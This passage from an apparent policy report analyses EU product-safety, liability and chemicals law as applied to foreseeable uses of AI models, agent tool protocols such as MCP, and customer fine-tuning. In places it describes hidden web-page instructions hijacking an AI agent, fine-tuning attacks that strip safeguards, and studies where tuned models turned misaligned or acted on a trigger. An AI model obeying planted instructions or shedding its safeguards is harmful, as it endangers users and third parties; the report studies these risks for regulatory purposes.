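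Article 6 lists what to consider when judging whether a product is safe. If it is reasonably foreseeable that people will use the product with other products, the assessment must cover how they affect each other, as with a drill and its battery. The assessment also covers separate items meant to "determine, change or complete" the way the product works, a description that would fit a scaffold. Article 6 also lists children and other vulnerable users, protection against malicious outsiders, and functions that learn or change.

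The Commission originally proposed a definition that referred to foreseeable conditions of "use or misuse", as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)346* shows, but the adopted text mentions only use. The change probably matters less than it seems, because Article 6 still covers products whose appearance is likely to lead people to use them in ways the maker did not design them for, such as a candle that looks like a cake.

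A drill is also a machine, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, sets the rules for its mechanical dangers. The general regulation covers only the risks that machinery law leaves out. Machinery law explicitly mentions misuse. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* define reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that is not intended in the instructions but "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". The AI Act's definition is similar but adds interaction with other systems.

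Machinery makers must first try to remove a danger through design, then add guards, and only then warn users about what remains. If drills often jam and twist the wrists of people on ladders, the maker should first consider adding a clutch that stops the motor, and then a printed warning.

The Commission's Blue Guide, its non-binding handbook on EU product rules, tells manufacturers to put themselves in the position of an average user. It considers a use reasonably foreseeable if it could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Applied to the drill, that test gives roughly these results:

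| What somebody does with the drill | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Drills a wall with the supplied battery | Intended use |
| Mixes plaster with a paddle, against the instructions | Foreseeable misuse, because people often do it |
| Fits another company's battery | Foreseeable use with another product |
| Turns the motor into a go-kart engine | Probably outside, because few users would think of it |
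| Breaks into a house with it | Outside, because it is predictable but unlawful |

The Blue Guide also says that some professional machine tools are meant for trained workers under an employer's supervision, and that the manufacturer is not responsible if a hire company rents one to untrained consumers. That is hard to reconcile with the recital about professional products that reach consumers. One way to do so is to ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen that consumers would use the product, or whether another company unexpectedly supplied it to them.

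Courts have decided in particular cases, often under national law, which kinds of misuse a manufacturer must anticipate. In 1981, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the maker of a refrigerant did not have to warn people against inhaling it to get high. In 1991, the same court considered a sweetened children's tea. Parents had let small children suck on bottles of it for long periods, and the children's teeth had decayed. The court held that the maker should have clearly warned parents of this risk.

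These were negligence cases and don't bind courts elsewhere, but they suggest that even when a use is predictable, a maker has to do less about it the further it is from the product's purpose. The parents were using the tea as a drink, though for too long. Some people predictably inhale chemicals, but inhaling a refrigerant has nothing to do with cooling.

Manufacturers also don't have to test every use they must consider. Article 9 of the General Product Safety Regulation requires them to analyse a product's risks internally before sale and draw up technical documentation. Where the risks call for it, the documentation must explain how the manufacturer dealt with them and include the results of any tests. The drill's maker need not test every battery on the market. It can design the drill to cut out when the voltage is wrong and test that feature with a few batteries.

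### Liability after harm

A safety authority can order a dangerous drill off the market before it hurts anybody, and liability law lets people claim compensation if it does. The main EU law on such claims is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless. Foreseeability therefore helps to determine how safe the product should have been.

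**Software as a product.** Article 4 of the Directive counts software as a product. Under a recital, this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The recital does not mention AI models. A model that customers use over the internet is probably software. It also fits the Directive's definition of a component, which is any tangible or intangible item integrated into a product or connected to it. A company that only publishes a model's parameters might argue that they are information, which is not a product under the recital. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

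Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use. Recital 46 defines this as the use the manufacturer describes, the ordinary use that follows from the product's design, and any use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which is the test the Blue Guide uses. It also includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration (Recital 31). A manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing every conceivable side effect, and under Article 15 it can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

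Article 7 also requires courts to consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the product being assessed. This does not make a manufacturer liable for everything its customers attach. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or not forbidding others.

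Suppose a customer gives a model a web browser, and the browser opens a page where an attacker has hidden instructions for AI agents. The model provider made neither the page nor the browser, but if it should have expected customers to connect browsers to the model, a court could ask whether people were entitled to expect the model to resist such instructions. The answer would depend on the model's own safety, whether or not the provider had approved that browser.

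**The time of assessment.** An ordinary drill is usually assessed as of the moment it goes on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control of a product, for instance because it can still supply updates, Article 7 refers to the moment when that control ends. A provider that hosts its own model could therefore be responsible for uses that became foreseeable only after release. It is less clear which moment applies to a provider that has published its model's parameters, because it can release a new version but can't replace the copies people already have.

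### The component maker's defence

Suppose a start-up sells a home assistant that is built on another company's general-purpose model and can control the oven. The assistant turns the oven to full heat and leaves it on, which starts a fire that damages a tenant's furniture.

As the assistant's manufacturer, the start-up is liable under Article 8 if the assistant was defective, even if the fault came from a component it chose to build in. The model provider is also liable if the model was defective and made the assistant defective. The tenant can then claim the whole sum from either company, and whichever pays can try to recover some of it from the other.

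Article 11 gives the model provider a defence. It escapes liability if it proves that the defect in the final product is "attributable to the design of that product" or to instructions the start-up gave it. How well this works depends on what went wrong:

- The model did what the start-up's software told it to do, and the start-up had not included a timer or a temperature limit. The model may not have been defective at all. If a court thought it was, the provider would still have a good case that the assistant's design was to blame.
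- The start-up told the model to switch the oven off after an hour, and the model ignored the instruction. The defence is weak, because the same failure could have occurred in a well-designed assistant.
- The model sometimes ignores such instructions, and the start-up had no independent cut-off. Each company can blame the other.

The Directive does not specify whether the defence succeeds when the design is only part of the cause, so a court will have to decide. Article 13 suggests that it should not, since a manufacturer's liability is not reduced merely because somebody else contributed to the damage. But the purpose of the defence is to protect suppliers from other companies' design mistakes, and it would rarely do so if the design had to be the only cause, because almost any accident with a component has more than one.

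The defence, as worded, does not depend on whether the provider could foresee the mistake, so a provider might expect some customers to leave out a timer and still escape liability when one does. Foreseeability affects whether the model was defective in the first place. If companies often connect models to ovens, the tenant can argue that a model should be cautious with ovens.

Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a provider can't rely on its own ignorance. The Code's rule on testing, by contrast, counts existing integrations only if the provider knows about them. EU countries can limit or drop the defence. According to the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it.

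Somebody hurt by an AI system can seldom explain how it works. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, Article 10 requires the court to presume it. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. The court can also order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, which could include its pre-release testing records. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

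The same presumption applies if a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, so duties before sale can affect liability afterwards. It is uncertain whether the risk assessment in Article 55 of the AI Act is such a requirement, because that article regulates systemic risks from models and was not written to protect individual buyers. The Code is voluntary, so breaching it would probably not trigger the presumption by itself.

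### Where the new liability rules apply

The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text covered only those after 9 December, and the old directive covered products marketed before that date, so neither applied to a product launched on the 9th. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. Claude Opus 5 came out in July, so it seems to fall under the old rules. But it is unclear how the date applies to a model that a company keeps supplying over the internet. A software update that substantially modifies a product also brings it under the new rules.

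The Directive takes effect through national laws, which the 27 member states must adopt by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in November, still counted Lithuania among the unfinished countries and expected many to miss the deadline. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts will be able to order suppliers and other companies outside the case to produce evidence. A model provider might therefore have to produce its test results even if the tenant sued only the start-up.

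If a country is late in writing the Directive into national law, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but the older rules may still apply to the claim.

Even where it applies, the Directive compensates only individuals. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. If an AI agent empties a company's bank account or sabotages its servers, the company cannot claim under the Directive. Discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim by themselves either. The Directive therefore does not cover much of what the AI Act calls systemic risk.

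The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people suing for negligence under national law, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (October 2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left, including who in the AI value chain should be responsible. Later that month, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the Parliament were split over whether to bring such rules back.

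### REACH and the uses customers report

A drill maker knows what finished product it is selling, but the maker of an industrial solvent may not know whether its customers will put it into paint, glue or cleaning fluid. REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, reduces this uncertainty by letting customers tell their suppliers how they use a substance.

Suppose a furniture factory wants to spray a hazardous solvent in a workshop. The process under Articles 14 and 37 is roughly this:

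1. The supplier registers the solvent and lists its *identified uses*. These are the uses it intends and those its customers have told it about in writing. If it makes or imports at least 10 tonnes a year, it must assess them.
2. If spraying is not on the list, the factory can notify the supplier, with enough detail about its process for an assessment.
3. The supplier assesses the use. If it can be safe, the supplier describes the necessary conditions in an *exposure scenario*, for instance how much ventilation the workshop needs and how many hours a day people may spray.
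4. If the supplier can't support the use for health or environmental reasons, it must tell the factory and the European Chemicals Agency why, in writing.
5. If the factory sprays anyway, or works outside the conditions in the scenario, it must normally make its own assessment and report to the agency. There are exceptions, for example for factories that use less than a tonne a year.

The supplier doesn't have to anticipate every use, so the customer can't assume that someone else has checked theirs. A factory can keep its process secret if it does the assessment itself.

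A bank that connects a model to its payment software currently has no duty to tell the model provider. A REACH-style rule would fill this gap by letting the bank report the use. The provider would then test a comparable setup, state conditions such as human approval of each payment, or advise against the use. If the bank removed the approval step, it would have to assess the consequences itself. The bank would have a reason to report, because otherwise it would have to pay for the assessment.

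The December 2024 draft of the Code had something like the last step, since it would have required some customers to test their own systems. But it had no procedure for customers to report a use and get an answer.

REACH depends on a measurement that AI lacks. For many substances, toxicologists can estimate a level of exposure below which they expect no harm. The assessor then calculates:

risk ratio = expected exposure ÷ level at which no harm is expected

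To use invented figures, if that level is 50 milligrams per cubic metre of air and spraying produces 20, the ratio is 0.4 and the risk is under control. If poor ventilation raises the exposure to 80, the ratio is 1.6 and the factory must change something. Nobody can calculate an equivalent safe level for an AI system's permission to make payments. A scaffold can also change what a model is able to do, whereas the solvent is equally toxic in every workshop. And although a factory may keep its ventilation for ten years, a software company can add a tool in an afternoon, after the assessment is finished.

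### What carries over to AI models

Product law's objective standard carries over well to general-purpose AI models. Foreseeability depends on what a careful manufacturer should have expected, so a company can't narrow its duty by not finding out. If the AI Office read recital (b) of the Code the same way, a provider's risk assessment would have to cover common kinds of integration even if the provider had never looked for them. Product law's treatment of connected products also carries over well, since Article 7 of the Product Liability Directive already addresses how other products affect the one in question.

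Product law also suggests that a use can be foreseeable even if the terms of service ban it. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI’s Intended Purpose Could Define Companies’ EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to screen job applications with its Copilot assistant, but someone at a company does so anyway. Under the AI Act, that company may have changed the system's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. Microsoft could still have predicted the use, much as a drill maker can predict that people will mix plaster with its drills. Whether Microsoft has to do anything about it is a separate question, and the Act puts the high-risk duties on the company that changed the purpose.

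The idea of distance from a purpose is hard to apply to general-purpose models. The German court could separate the tea from the refrigerant because each had an obvious purpose. A general-purpose model can write poems, check contracts and run a terminal, and its provider advertises many of these uses. If everything the provider has not forbidden counts as intended, there is almost no misuse left to foresee, but there are too many intended uses to examine one by one. If the provider could instead choose a narrow purpose, it could reduce its duty by describing the model narrowly, even though everybody knows the model can do more.

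In machinery law, the category of *partly completed machinery* seems more promising. It covers products that can't perform a specific application by themselves and are meant only for building into other machinery. An industrial robot arm sold without a gripper is a typical example. Its maker must supply assembly instructions and state which safety requirements the arm already meets, and whoever completes the machine assesses it as a whole. A model resembles the arm when a customer builds it into an agent. But the arm does nothing useful until somebody finishes it, whereas millions of people may already use the same model through its provider's own chatbot. Another difference is that the arm's maker can state its reach and lifting power in advance, and adding a gripper won't change them.

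The biggest mismatch is the word "lawful". The Blue Guide and the Product Liability Directive do not require manufacturers to foresee criminal use. This is sensible for drills, because a burglar can use one to break into only one house at a time. Article 3(13) of the AI Act omits the word, and the Code requires providers to plan for attackers. A provider that used the Blue Guide's test in its cyber-offence assessment would leave out attackers, who are the assessment's main subject. REACH has a similar limit, because a criminal group will not report that it has built a hacking agent, even if a hospital might report that it has connected a model to its patient records.

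## Does publishing an agent kit or tool protocol make its uses foreseeable?

Model providers publish much of the software their customers use to build agents. An *agent development kit* is ready-made scaffold code that runs the loop between a model and its tools, keeps a record of the task and applies the permissions the builder sets. A *tool protocol* is a common format for messages between an AI application and outside tools. Providers publish both because they want others to connect things to their models, so they may find it harder to claim later that they did not expect a particular connection.

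### One call through the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. *MCP Concepts*, an online guide, calls the application that a person uses, such as a chatbot, the *host*. The host contains a *client*, which handles the connection, and a *server* is a program that offers tools. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced the current version on 28 July, it gave the example of a search for "otters". A call like that goes roughly as follows:

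1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server returns their names and descriptions, and the host adds these to the model's input.
2. The model writes a request to use the tool called "search" with the word "otters".
3. The host checks its permissions, and the client sends the request to the server.
4. The server runs the search and returns the result. If it first needs something from the user, such as a confirmation, it asks for that instead, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.
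5. The host adds the result to the model's next input, and the model carries on.

The host's builder or user chooses the server, and nobody has to tell the model provider. The project's example request includes the application's name but not the model's, so the server's author may not know which model is using the tool either.

Before MCP, every pairing of a model with a tool needed its own connector. ITmedia's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* explains that with a shared protocol, each model and each tool needs adapting only once. Ten models and 1,000 tools would once have needed 10,000 connectors, but with MCP they need about 1,010 pieces of software. A server written for one company's model will therefore usually work with another's.

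### Kits, protocols and their use

The main kits and protocols from the three largest American developers are:

| Name | Released by | First release | Function | Now run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic | November 2024 | Connects applications to tools | Agentic AI Foundation |
| Agents SDK | OpenAI | March 2025 | Agent kit | OpenAI |
| Agent Development Kit | Google | April 2025 | Agent kit | Google |
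| Agent2Agent | Google | April 2025 | Lets agents exchange messages and tasks | Linux Foundation |
| Claude Agent SDK | Anthropic | September 2025, under this name | Agent kit | Anthropic |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agent kits both support MCP. OpenAI added it in March 2025, according to AlgeriaTech. Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* reports that Anthropic's kit gained test versions of two MCP features in October 2026, one for long tasks and one for asking the user to confirm something.

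Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). By October 2026, the foundation had 305 member organisations (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software packages in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. The figure for November 2025 was just over 90 million. Soria Parra and Delimarsky lead the project, and Diario TI points out that nobody has independently verified the numbers. Downloads also overstate how many people build with MCP, because automated systems often fetch the same package every time they rebuild a program.

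Figures for actual use are less complete. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that by August, ChatGPT users' tool calls through MCP had reached 98 times their January level, but it doesn't give the January figure. Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, told the Model Context Protocol project that agents make nearly 20% of Honeycomb's monthly interactive queries. Providers almost certainly know that customers connect tools this way.

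### The argument that publication is evidence

Appendix 3.2 of the Code covers integrations planned or considered for a model, and known integrations already in use with similar models. It seems odd for a Signatory to say it never considered an integration that it has documented, promoted or listed. This is an inference from the Code's wording, and no regulator, court or published legal analysis is known to have adopted it.

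Foreseeability is easiest to infer from a company's own marketing. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) promotes connections to Shopify, HubSpot and Atlassian. It also announces that a connector from Carta, which will help Claude draft and issue company shares, is "coming soon". This is a plan in the ordinary sense of the word, but Anthropic could object that the connector is for Claude, a product that runs on several models, whereas the appendix asks about plans "for the model". Still, if Anthropic intends to put its next model into the same product, that model will have the product's connectors too.

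The AI Act already uses published material in a similar way to determine an AI system's intended purpose. That rule doesn't apply to models, but if a company's documentation is good evidence of what it intended, it should also be some evidence of what it had considered.

A public directory also supports the argument, because it is evidence of what the company knows. Anthropic says there are more than 10,000 MCP connectors for Claude. If a connector is listed in Anthropic's own marketplace, the company can hardly deny knowing that it exists. But the listing does not show that anybody uses the connector, and for integrations with similar models, the appendix requires current use.

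The design of MCP matters more here than who published it. A Signatory can disregard a known integration if it can rule out a similar use of its own model. If the integration uses a custom-built connector, the Signatory might argue that nobody would rewrite the code for a different model. An MCP tool may need no rewriting, so one used with GPT-6 Astra can usually work with Claude the same day. This applies as much to OpenAI, which adopted the protocol, as to Anthropic, which invented it.

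The date of publication also matters. Soria Parra and Delimarsky's post of November 2026 promotes a server that lets people direct robots, from robot dogs to industrial machines, in ordinary language. The post can't show what Anthropic knew when it released Opus 5 in July, but it would be relevant to the next model.

### The reply

An open protocol accepts any tool, so a company can know that customers will connect tools without knowing which ones. Soria Parra and Delimarsky, two maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), write that when it launched they "could not have imagined" how creative its users would be. In July another maintainer, Nick Cooper, told the MCP project that he looked forward to "the unexpected things people build with it". If its maintainers can't predict its uses, publishing the protocol can hardly amount to planning them all.

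This is a good answer to the claim that the publisher foresaw a particular tool, but it is weaker if the claim is about a type of tool. Two years after the launch, the same maintainers can list music software, 3D design and robots. A provider can expect somebody to connect a robot without knowing who it will be.

Another part of the reply is that the company that builds the system should be responsible for it. ITmedia's *「48ドルの返金が4800ドルに」 AIエージェントの暴走を止める、本番運用の勘所* reports a talk by Angie Jones, a vice-president of the Agentic AI Foundation, about an imaginary customer-service agent that refunds $4,800 instead of $48. The order data gives the price as 4,800 cents, but the model drops the word "cents" when it calls the refund tool. Jones said that the model made the mistake, but the team that built the system has to bear the result.

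The team could have capped refunds at the price of the order. But the model's provider could have found the same weakness without knowing about the shop, by testing the model with any tool that takes amounts in cents. Jones's example shows that the builder needs its own safeguards, but the provider still has a reason to test.

The last objection is that companies will publish less if publication counts against them. A Signatory can't stop documenting its model altogether, because the Transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice* (Zacherl 2025, an unofficial online copy) requires it to give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations when integrating it, normally within 14 days of a request. But tutorials, worked examples and directories are mostly optional, and a cautious lawyer might advise a company to drop them.

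Measure 5.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists "specialised communication protocols" for agents among its examples of safety measures, so it would be bad if the Code discouraged open protocols. But a company would gain less from silence than it might seem, because the market research the Code requires should turn up the popular MCP servers anyway. Publication mostly makes it easier to prove what a careful company would have known.

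### A default, an example and an unlisted server

Suppose a provider's agent kit, by default, gives the model a terminal and a file editor and asks the user to approve each command. The provider chose this setup and expects many builders to keep it. The objection that builders could connect unlimited tools doesn't apply here, because there is only one default and the provider can run it. This is a planned setup for the model, so tests should reflect it where it is relevant to the risk.

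If the provider also built a setting into the kit that turns off the approval step, it would struggle to argue that it had never considered agents that run without approval.

A default can also include content that the provider did not write. For individual subscribers, Anthropic turns on by default a feature of Claude and Claude Code that lets MCP servers supply *skills*, which are instructions that tell the model how to carry out longer tasks with the server's tools. Users install nothing, and the skills change whenever the server's owner updates them. Diario TI notes that the announcement does not explain how skills are reviewed. Anthropic has clearly planned for its models to receive other companies' instructions, but it can't test instructions that those companies haven't written yet.

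People at the company write and review its official documentation, so someone there has considered the examples in it. How much this proves about foreseeability depends on the example. A sample search for otters shows that the provider considered search tools, but a test would not need to involve otters. A tutorial that shows step by step how to let an agent delete customer records is much stronger evidence, because the provider has taught builders to give a model that permission. A test would have to reproduce the permission to delete, but not the particular database.

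It also matters who publishes the example. The post about robots appeared on the MCP project's blog a year after Anthropic gave up control of the project, and a foundation's enthusiasm for industrial robots doesn't show that Anthropic planned for them. But David Soria Parra, who co-wrote the post, created MCP with a colleague at Anthropic, so the company would find it difficult to deny knowing about the robots. The post is therefore better evidence that Anthropic knew about this use than that it planned for it, and that knowledge counts only if people are using the robot server with a similar model.

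Suppose an engineer at a water company writes an unlisted MCP server that opens and closes valves, and keeps it on the company's own network. Publishing the protocol is not enough to make this use foreseeable, because the provider did not consider this integration and does not know about it. The provider only made the connection technically possible, which the new Product Liability Directive does not treat as consent to a connection.

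The provider may still have to consider controlling machinery as a type of use, because recital (b) of the Code covers reasonably foreseeable software around the model. The provider could also come across this particular server if the engineer posts the code online and other water companies copy it, since the Code lists monitoring software repositories as an example of how to follow a model's use after release. The provider would then know about the integration when it tested its next model.

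### Warnings and bans

If a provider's documentation tells builders not to let an agent make payments without human approval, the provider has considered agents that make payments. It would be perverse to treat the provider worse for this than a competitor that said nothing. It is more sensible to accept that the use is expected and count the warning when estimating how often harm will follow. A provider that wanted a low estimate would then need some evidence that builders heed the warning.

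The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a confirmation step that can turn a warning into a technical check. Supabase, a database company, told the MCP project that its own tools can use this step before they start a paid project or run a query that would delete data. However, each server's developer decides whether to ask for confirmation. A provider that tests its model only with carefully built servers would learn little about what the model does with carelessly or maliciously built ones.

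Banning a use helps a company's case more than warning against it. Measure 4.2 of the Code names usage restrictions as one way to limit a model's release, so they are clearly relevant. A company has a fair case that it did not plan a use if it forbids the use, doesn't promote it and has no product that needs it. The ban won't help much if the company's own tutorials show builders how to do what its policy forbids.

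For a known integration, however, a ban can reduce a use without excluding it. Suppose 10,000 customers would connect a model to hacking tools if the terms allowed it, and 50 would still do so if the terms banned it. Those 50 are probably the customers who worry a regulator most. The attackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 used Claude Code and MCP tools despite Anthropic's terms.

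An open protocol also leaves a provider with few ways to enforce a ban. The provider can remove a server from its own marketplace, but the server will still run in any compatible application. To stop the use, the provider has to control access to the model, for instance by closing accounts or blocking requests that include a forbidden tool's description. If it finds customers are bypassing these controls and the use continues, it knows about the use and has not excluded it, even if its terms of service prohibit it.

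## Must a provider anticipate its customers' fine-tuning?

Unlike a tool protocol, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so a customer's version can behave differently from the one the provider tested, even in the same scaffold. The Code requires Signatories to plan for fine-tuning in general, especially by people who want to remove a model's safeguards, but it does not require them to assess each customer's version separately.

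### How a customer fine-tunes a closed model

A *closed* model is one whose parameters the provider keeps to itself. Customers can still fine-tune some closed models through an online service. Suppose an insurer wants a model to write claims letters in its house style. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* and Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describe a process that goes roughly like this:

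1. The insurer uploads a file of example conversations, each with a request and the reply it wants. Microsoft requires at least 10 examples and suggests starting with 50 good ones, though hundreds or thousands work better.
2. Software screens the file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds too much, the job fails.
3. Training makes replies like those in the file more likely. Microsoft uses *low-rank adaptation*, which trains a small set of numbers instead of all the model's parameters, and the job takes minutes to hours.
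4. Another program simulates a conversation with the tuned model and scores its answers in the same four categories. If the scores are too high, the insurer can't deploy the model.
5. The insurer gets a private version that runs on Microsoft's servers. It can send requests to this version but does not receive the parameters.

Microsoft's description of its screening covers GPT-4o and similar models, and newer ones may go through other checks. Google's process is much the same from the customer's side. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* also describes an optional evaluation after training, but the sample code scores fluency, not safety.

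In *reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer supplies tasks and a way of grading answers, and training favours the answers that score well. What the model learns then depends on the grader as well as the data, so the provider can find out less by screening the uploaded file.

### Which providers offer it in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its own fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026, and in July it cut off existing customers that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. A tuned model runs only until its base model retires. GPT-4.1 retires on 14 January 2027, so a version tuned on the last possible day would last about a week. According to a user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, only GPT-4.1 models and the reasoning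 model o4-mini were still open to tuning.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud and is still adding to its fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from a private trial to general availability, but with restricted access. Its fine-tuning guide from the same month also lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and four models with public parameters. Microsoft has scheduled the GPT-4.1 models for retirement on 14 October, while existing customers can keep training GPT-4o under an extension.

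Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* still documented Gemini tuning in August 2026, but it is less clear which models can be tuned. *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), from the news aggregator StreamingMeme, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 2.5 series, so the "Pro" in its headline is the older 2.5 Pro. In *Allowlist request*, Dev_Team1, a developer asking Google for access, understood that tuning of the 3.1 models was a restricted preview.

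Customers tend to get fine-tuning for models a generation or so behind the newest. Amazon opened fine-tuning of Anthropic's small Claude 3 Haiku model in 2024, but no such service is known for Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Microsoft made fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available about nine months after the model came out in August 2025.

### Where the Code deals with fine-tuning

According to the glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, one model may have many versions, "such as versions fine-tuned for different purposes". The glossary doesn't specify who did the fine-tuning, so a customer's version can count. In risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, those versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A fine-tuned version inside a popular app might therefore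 be included, but the insurer's letter-writer would not be.

Appendix 3.2 also lists fine-tuning as an elicitation method. If the Signatory sells fine-tuning or publishes the model's parameters, the misuse actors in its scenarios can fine-tune the model. Its testers must match those actors, so they should fine-tune it too. The minimum on expected use fits fine-tuning less well, because it refers to integrations and gives scaffolds and tools as its examples.

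The Code addresses fine-tuning most explicitly in its requirements for safeguards. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how the Signatory releases the model. Appendix 3.3 requires the Signatory to test this robustness, and to test it more thoroughly the more its conclusion about risk depends on the safeguards. If a Signatory lets customers fine-tune its model and considers the cyber risk acceptable because the model refuses to help attackers, it has to find out whether the refusals survive fine-tuning. The testing can be much less thorough if the model could not carry out a serious attack even without refusals.

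A Signatory that opens fine-tuning months after release changes how it distributes the model and may make the model's guardrails easier to remove. Appendix 1.3.3 lists both as sources of risk. It would make sense to choose this moment as a trigger point for new tests, though the Code does not name it as one.

### The one-third rule

The one-third threshold for modifiers comes from the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. The law firm Freshfields explains that the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the Commission assumes it does above the threshold. The rule applies only to downstream companies; according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), fine-tuning by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the one-third threshold in April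 2026, and no later revision is known.

An annex to the guidelines from the European Commission (2025) allows companies to estimate compute from a model's architecture, as the formula earlier in the report does. For a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is:

5 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

Suppose the model has 10^11 *active parameters* (the ones it uses for each token), and a customer tunes it on 10^8 tokens, roughly 75 million English words. The job takes:

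6 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^19

This is about 280,000 times less than the threshold. To reach it, the customer would need about 28 trillion tokens, more than many developers use to train a model from scratch. Hardly any customer of a fine-tuning service will become a provider this way.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, its threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, presents these fallback figures as the normal thresholds. For the model in the example, that would make the threshold five times too low.

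A modifier above the threshold must document only its own changes, training data and copyright policy. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

The high threshold spares the insurer a systemic-risk assessment, which it could not carry out and has no reason to attempt. It also leaves the original provider as the only company with duties under Article 55 for nearly all tuned versions of a model with systemic risk. If those duties covered only the version the provider released, the rule would leave a gap, because a small amount of training can have large effects.

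### What a small job can change

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service on 6,000 coding examples. In each, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the tuned model questions unrelated to programming, and another model graded the answers. On eight selected questions, the tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

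A model tuned on secure code showed no such change. Neither did a model tuned on insecure code that the user in each example had requested for a computer security class. That code was just as insecure, so the change seems to depend on the assistant deceiving the user in the training examples. In another version of the experiment, the model behaved badly only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt.

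Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. The tuned models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) also found the effect after reinforcement fine-tuning. Training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it, which is encouraging for a provider that notices the problem.

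All three studies used deliberately bad data, which few insurers would upload. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) instead tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it fully complied with rose from about 5% to about 32%. That model is now very old, and its successors may be less affected, but the study shows that a customer can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to.

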